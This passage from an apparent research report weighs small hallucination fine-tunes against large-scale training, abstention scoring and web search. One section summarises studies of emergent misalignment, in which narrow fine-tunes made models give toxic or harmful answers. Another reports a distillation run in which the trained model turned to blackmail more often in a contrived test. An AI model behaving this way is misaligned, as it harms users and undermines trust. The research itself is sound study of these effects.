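| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo's answers | Absent |

The second and third rows show that replacing 7% of the answers removed the trait, but deleting the same 7% had almost no effect. The researchers suspect that related behaviour in the remaining answers still passes on the trait, though they can't yet identify which answers are responsible. They think the trait is unlikely to travel through hidden patterns that only work between models with the same starting weights, because the teacher and the student started from different weights.

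For hallucination, this suggests giving the model a good answer to a problem prompt instead of only deleting the bad one. Deletion sometimes works, as when Gekhman and colleagues prevented most of the damage from unknown facts by leaving them out, presumably because the harm came from learning those particular facts. But date confusion was apparently consistent with so much of Gemini's other behaviour that the model could pick it up without any examples that mentioned dates.

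The finding also complicates the advice to let a model write its own training answers. Doing so keeps the model from picking up another model's habits, but it may preserve its own bad ones. Abstention training partly avoids this problem because the developer replaces the model's wrong answers with admissions of ignorance. A fault that appears in many kinds of answer, such as a tendency to sound too certain, would be harder to remove this way.

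Some traits spread from even less data. In one run, the researchers used Gemini's answers on only 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all from a safety dataset and all refused either by Gemini or in the Olmo data. The trained model then resorted to blackmail more often in a contrived test scenario. All these experiments started from a base model, which had not yet learned to behave as an assistant. A finished chat model would probably learn less from the same examples.

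### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of a narrow dataset having broad effects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned chat models on about 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts, and the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

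Training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational, so flawed code alone was not enough. The model probably learned to act like a malicious assistant in general, because such an assistant would give users bad code without warning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that training on narrow sets of incorrect answers in many domains activated internal components that correspond to misaligned characters, and that these components could be used to steer a model towards or away from misalignment.

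Incorrect answers in general are much closer to hallucination than insecure code is. A developer who trained a model on thousands of confident falsehoods might make it less safe as well as less accurate. A few wrong labels in a hallucination dataset are a much smaller worry, since the data in these experiments consisted largely or entirely of bad answers.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided both the misalignment and a loss of truthfulness in most cases, while keeping over 90% of task performance. For models that developers can only fine-tune through a company's interface, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. The recipe already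 includes a moderate learning rate and few passes over the data to protect capability, and these should reduce this risk too.

Fine-tuning on bad advice can make small models misaligned too. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B separately on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, with ordinary chat data making up half of each training set. Five of the six models showed negligible misalignment, but the Qwen model trained on financial advice gave misaligned responses 18% of the time. The same kinds of bad advice had caused broad misalignment in earlier work, so the researchers credit the chat data with suppressing it in the other five.

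Small fine-tunes can also have broad beneficial effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a small amount of harmless data, even data unrelated to alignment, can reverse the misalignment.

### Looking for effects outside the target

A narrow dataset can thus make a model better or worse at things its developer never considered, and a multiple-choice test such as MMLU is unlikely to detect the change. This also applies to hallucination training, since base models trained on HypoTermInstruct had larger drops in their safety scores than in their MMLU scores.

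A single safety score may not be enough either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour before and after fine-tuning, using prompts unrelated to the training data. It also tracks capability, coherence and refusals, so that testers don't mistake confused answers for misaligned ones. Across 8 open models and 13 datasets, fine-tuned models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways.

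A developer could check a hallucination fine-tune the same way, by collecting written answers from the original and trained models to a few hundred requests for advice, opinions, role play and help with harmful tasks. Each behaviour needs its own score. If the trained model refuses more dangerous requests but also gives worse medical advice, the two changes could cancel out in an overall average.

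## What does large-scale training do that a small fine-tune cannot?

Large-scale training can add many new facts to a model, while a small fine-tune mostly changes when the model guesses. Arete-27B was one example. The same split appears among leading models, some of which have broad knowledge and guess freely, while others have less knowledge and rarely guess.

### Knowledge sets the ceiling

The AA-Omniscience index, now called the Net Score, is right answers minus wrong ones. If a model abstained on exactly the questions it would otherwise get wrong, its score would equal its accuracy. Abstention training can move a model towards that maximum, but only better recall can raise the maximum.

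In the original version of the test, accuracy rose clearly with size among open-weight models, but the index didn't follow size in the same way. Jackson and colleagues found that Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, had a higher index than other models of similar or larger size. Closed models also ranked differently on accuracy and the index. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5 at its high setting. But Haiku got about 22% wrong and GPT-5 about 49%, so Haiku, the cheaper model, had the higher index, roughly −6 compared with −10. If GPT-5 had abstained on every question it got wrong, its index would have been 39, compared with 4.8 for the best model in the paper.

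Size improves accuracy because a larger model can store more of the enormous number of facts that pretraining supplies. If a test's questions were sampled from a million equally obscure facts, a fine-tune that taught the model 5,000 of them perfectly would raise its accuracy by at most half a percentage point. But post-training can change how often a model of any size guesses.

Models' knowledge also varies by field. No model led in all six fields that Jackson and colleagues tested. Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable in law and software engineering, and Grok 4 in health and science. A hospital or law firm should look at the results for its own field before deciding that a model needs fine-tuning.

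### The leading models in autumn 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the test, which removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These changes lowered Net Scores by 2 points on average, so older scores aren't comparable with new ones. The new version also has a public subset, on which 86 models scored almost the same as on the private questions. Anyone can use that subset to test a fine-tune, provided they keep it out of the training data.

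The table uses version 1.1 only. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the rates for Opus and the two Gemini models. Figures with an asterisk are calculated. If h is the hallucination rate as a fraction and N is the Net Score divided by 100, accuracy is (N + h)/(1 + h).

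| Model | Hallucination rate (%) | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59 | 68 or more* | 19 or less* | 49 or more* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 69* | 68 | 22* | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50 | 65* | 17* | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11 | 59* | 5* | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4 | 49 or less* | 2 to 4* | 46 or less* |

GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy is inferred from its rank. Artificial Analysis places it second only to Claude Fable 5.2, so it should be at least as accurate as the older Fable 5.1. Argon's Net Score was no higher than Fable 5.1's, which puts an upper limit on its accuracy. These aren't all the newest models, as Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18.

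Astra got fewer than one in five of all the test questions wrong, so its 59% is less alarming than it sounds. Argon answered at most half the questions correctly, which makes its 4% less impressive.

Which model is best depends on the ratio of the harm a wrong answer does to the good a right one does. Carbon beats Opus once that ratio reaches about 0.5, and Argon beats Carbon only if it is at least roughly 4.

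### Could a small fine-tune close the gap?

Opus and Carbon differ much more in how often they guess than in how much they get right. This suggests that some strong models guess more than they need to, and that developers' choices greatly affect how often a model guesses. It doesn't show that fine-tuning on a few thousand examples would make one model behave like the other.

The comparison can't support that, because these are finished products that differ in their pretraining data, their post-training and probably their size. Carbon may abstain well because it has a better internal signal of what it knows, and a small fine-tune might not give Opus the same signal. Even Carbon and Argon, both Gemini models, are hard to compare. Carbon was released four weeks after Argon and gives at least 10 more right answers per 100 questions, along with perhaps two more wrong ones. Carbon may be answering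 questions that Argon declined, which is quite possible but would require about 80% of those extra answers to be right. It could also know more than Argon does.

A rough calculation shows another difficulty. Suppose a fine-tune changed the numbers of Opus's right and wrong answers by the same proportions as in three experiments from earlier sections. Binary RAR is the all-or-nothing RL reward tested on Qwen3-8B, and *ConfQA* trained Llama 3.1 70B on 3,000 questions.

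| Proportions taken from | Right answers lost | Wrong answers removed | Opus, right / wrong (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tune | – | – | 65 / 17 | 50 | 48 |
| Binary RAR on PopQA | 12% | 62% | 58 / 7 | 15 | 51 |
| Binary RAR on GPQA | 9% | 43% | 59 / 10 | 24 | 49 |
| *ConfQA* on SimpleQA, no instruction | 14% | 25% | 56 / 13 | 30 | 44 |

The hallucination rate falls a lot in every row, but the Net Score barely rises in two of them and drops in the third. Opus has nearly four right answers for every wrong one, so losing a tenth of the right answers costs about as much as removing four tenths of the wrong ones gains. In general, the Net Score rises only if

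(share of wrong answers removed) / (share of right answers lost) > (right answers) / (wrong answers)

The right-hand side was 0.29 for Qwen3-8B on PopQA, so almost any sensible abstention training would have helped. It is 3.8 for Opus and about 13 for Carbon. Better models need more selective training, unless errors are much more harmful than the Net Score assumes. At a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, for example, all three versions would beat the original Opus.

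These are illustrations rather than forecasts. Opus already abstains on about half of the questions it can't answer, so its remaining errors may be harder to recognise than Qwen's were. But a stronger model may also have a clearer signal of its own uncertainty that training can use.

### What developers disclose about full post-training

The fall in hallucination from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is a good example of what large-scale training can do. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop in the hallucination rate from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If Sol had answered half the questions correctly, wrong answers would have fallen from 46% of the total to about 23%. (The 51% and the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra come from different versions of the test, so they don't show that the newer model guesses more.)

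Models fine-tuned to abstain usually give fewer right answers. In a new model, larger gains from pretraining can hide this loss. If Astra knew the answers to an additional 10% of the questions compared with Sol, but declined 6% that it could have answered, accuracy would still rise by 4 points. Users would be better off either way, but the rise doesn't show that the training avoided over-refusal.

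OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is too general to attribute the fall in hallucination to one stage. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises "a significant step up on factuality and coding" for a smaller model, but this also compares finished models, so it can't show how much a few thousand well-chosen examples contributed.

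OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, evaluates hallucinations and has a section on cases that users flagged. A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect such cases on almost any subject. Most developers of small fine-tunes have to guess which questions will make the model hallucinate, or take them from a public dataset that covers one kind of question.

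Full post-training can also mix this data with everything else the model has to learn. That may matter because, as earlier sections showed, examples of admitting ignorance don't necessarily teach a model to notice missing context, and RL on solvable mathematics can undo abstention. Someone who starts from the finished model can only add a correction at the end, but a developer who controls the whole process can add examples for each situation, include data that preserves other skills, and go back to an earlier checkpoint if something breaks.

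Models can still lose capability with large-scale training, though. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about codebases. Artificial Analysis found that the newer model was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. Rewards for factual accuracy can also teach a model to say less, but no evidence links this drop to work on hallucination.

Developers' own figures also need some care. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed several of GPT-6 Astra's published metrics after launch, including its hallucination result. An OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact checkpoint, the software around the model and the run. Many of the capability losses reported in papers on small fine-tunes are no larger than this noise.

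### Do results from small models hold at the frontier?

Most of the controlled experiments on hallucination used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The closest evidence for larger models comes from *ConfQA*, HALT and FLAME, which trained Llama models with 70 billion parameters. All three reduced wrong statements, so the basic effect isn't limited to small models. But these Llama models date from 2023 and 2024, and an independent attempt to reproduce FLAME at 70 billion parameters found a smaller improvement. Scale AI trained a slightly larger and much newer Nemotron model, but not to reduce hallucination.

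Some findings suggest that larger models should be easier to train. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, the larger Qwen model benefited more from a small number of labels. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested had some usable uncertainty, and GPT-5.2 was overconfident in Park and colleagues' test, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

Other findings suggest the opposite. The stronger of PKUE's two models gained less from training, perhaps because it already recalled most of what it could. Side effects may also grow with model size, as emergent misalignment did in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Frontier models also do long tasks with tools, so they have more abilities that training could damage.

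My best guess would be that the direction of the effect carries over but its size doesn't.

 The calculation for Opus gives one reason, since a model that is usually right has more to lose from abstaining.

Outsiders can't easily settle the question because many leading models are closed. TrustList's directory entry *GPT-6.1 Terra* lists fine-tuning as unsupported. Developers can fine-tune models with downloadable weights, but these are weaker. In late October 2026, the best of them scored 32 on Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 36 for Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5. A company that switched from Opus to an open model just to fine-tune it against hallucination would probably lose far more capability from the switch than from the training.

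### What each approach costs

Scale AI's profiling fine-tune took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186. GPT-6 Astra's training run used more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era"* (2026). A cluster of that size uses 27 GPU-hours in about one second and would cost roughly $16.5 million a day at Scale AI's hourly price. OpenAI presumably pays less per hour, but large training runs last much longer than a day.

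The cost of a large training run isn't directly comparable to that of a small fine-tune, because the large run also improves coding, science and other abilities. A company already training a new model can add examples about hallucination at little extra cost. For everyone else, the realistic alternatives to a small fine-tune are a better prompt, a different model or a search tool.

Training is often the cheapest part of a small fine-tune. Sorting 5,000 questions into known and unknown requires generating 850,000 short answers. At GPT-6.1 Terra's prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, this would cost about $210, assuming 150 prompt tokens and 20 answer tokens each. Testing can cost more. Artificial Analysis found that tasks in the Intelligence Index cost an average of $0.96 with GPT-6.1 Terra and $10.04 with Opus 5.5 at its highest setting. At those rates,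 running 100 long tasks before and after training would cost between about $190 and $2,000.

These costs also recur with each new model, because the fine-tune and the sorted facts apply to only one set of weights, and new models can arrive quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts four Google releases in seven weeks. Before paying for a fine-tune, a company should check whether another finished model already abstains the way the company wants.

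### When search does better

A model with web search can look up what it doesn't know, as in Meta's design for *ConfQA*, so the error rates on AA-Omniscience overstate how often it will be wrong.

Suppose a search produces the right answer 80% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. The table shows what would happen if each model searched only when it didn't give a definite answer from memory. The few partly correct answers count as unsure.

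| Approach | Right / wrong from memory (%) | Right / wrong with search (%) | Questions searched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, searching when unsure | 65 / 17 | 79 / 21 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, searching when unsure | 59 / 5 | 88 / 12 | 37 |
| Either model, always searching | – | 80 / 20 | 100 |

Carbon starts with fewer right answers than Opus but ends with more, because it searches for many of the answers that Opus guesses. The effect is even larger for the 2025 models on the original test. Under the same assumption, Claude 4.5 Haiku would reach about 66% and GPT-5 only 48%, although GPT-5 got more than twice as many answers right before searching. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit systems with search tools, so a small abstention fine-tune is more useful in such a system than on its own.

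The table also implies that a system should always search if the search is more reliable than the model's definite answers from memory. In that case, abstention training adds little except speed. Carbon's definite answers are right about 93% of the time, so searching for those too would lower its accuracy. Opus's are right 79% of the time, about the same as the search.

Search works better than either kind of training for private or recent facts. TrustList gives Terra's knowledge cutoff as June 1, 2026, so training it to be more cautious would not teach it what happened in July. A company that fine-tuned a model on its price list would have to retrain it whenever a price changed. Looking up the list is cheaper and gives users a source to check.

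Search doesn't help when no reliable source has the answer, and it can replace an extrinsic hallucination with an intrinsic one if the model misreads what it finds. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model also has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can choose good search terms. A model that mistakes a specialist acronym for a more common one may search for the wrong thing, find a reliable page about it and answer confidently.
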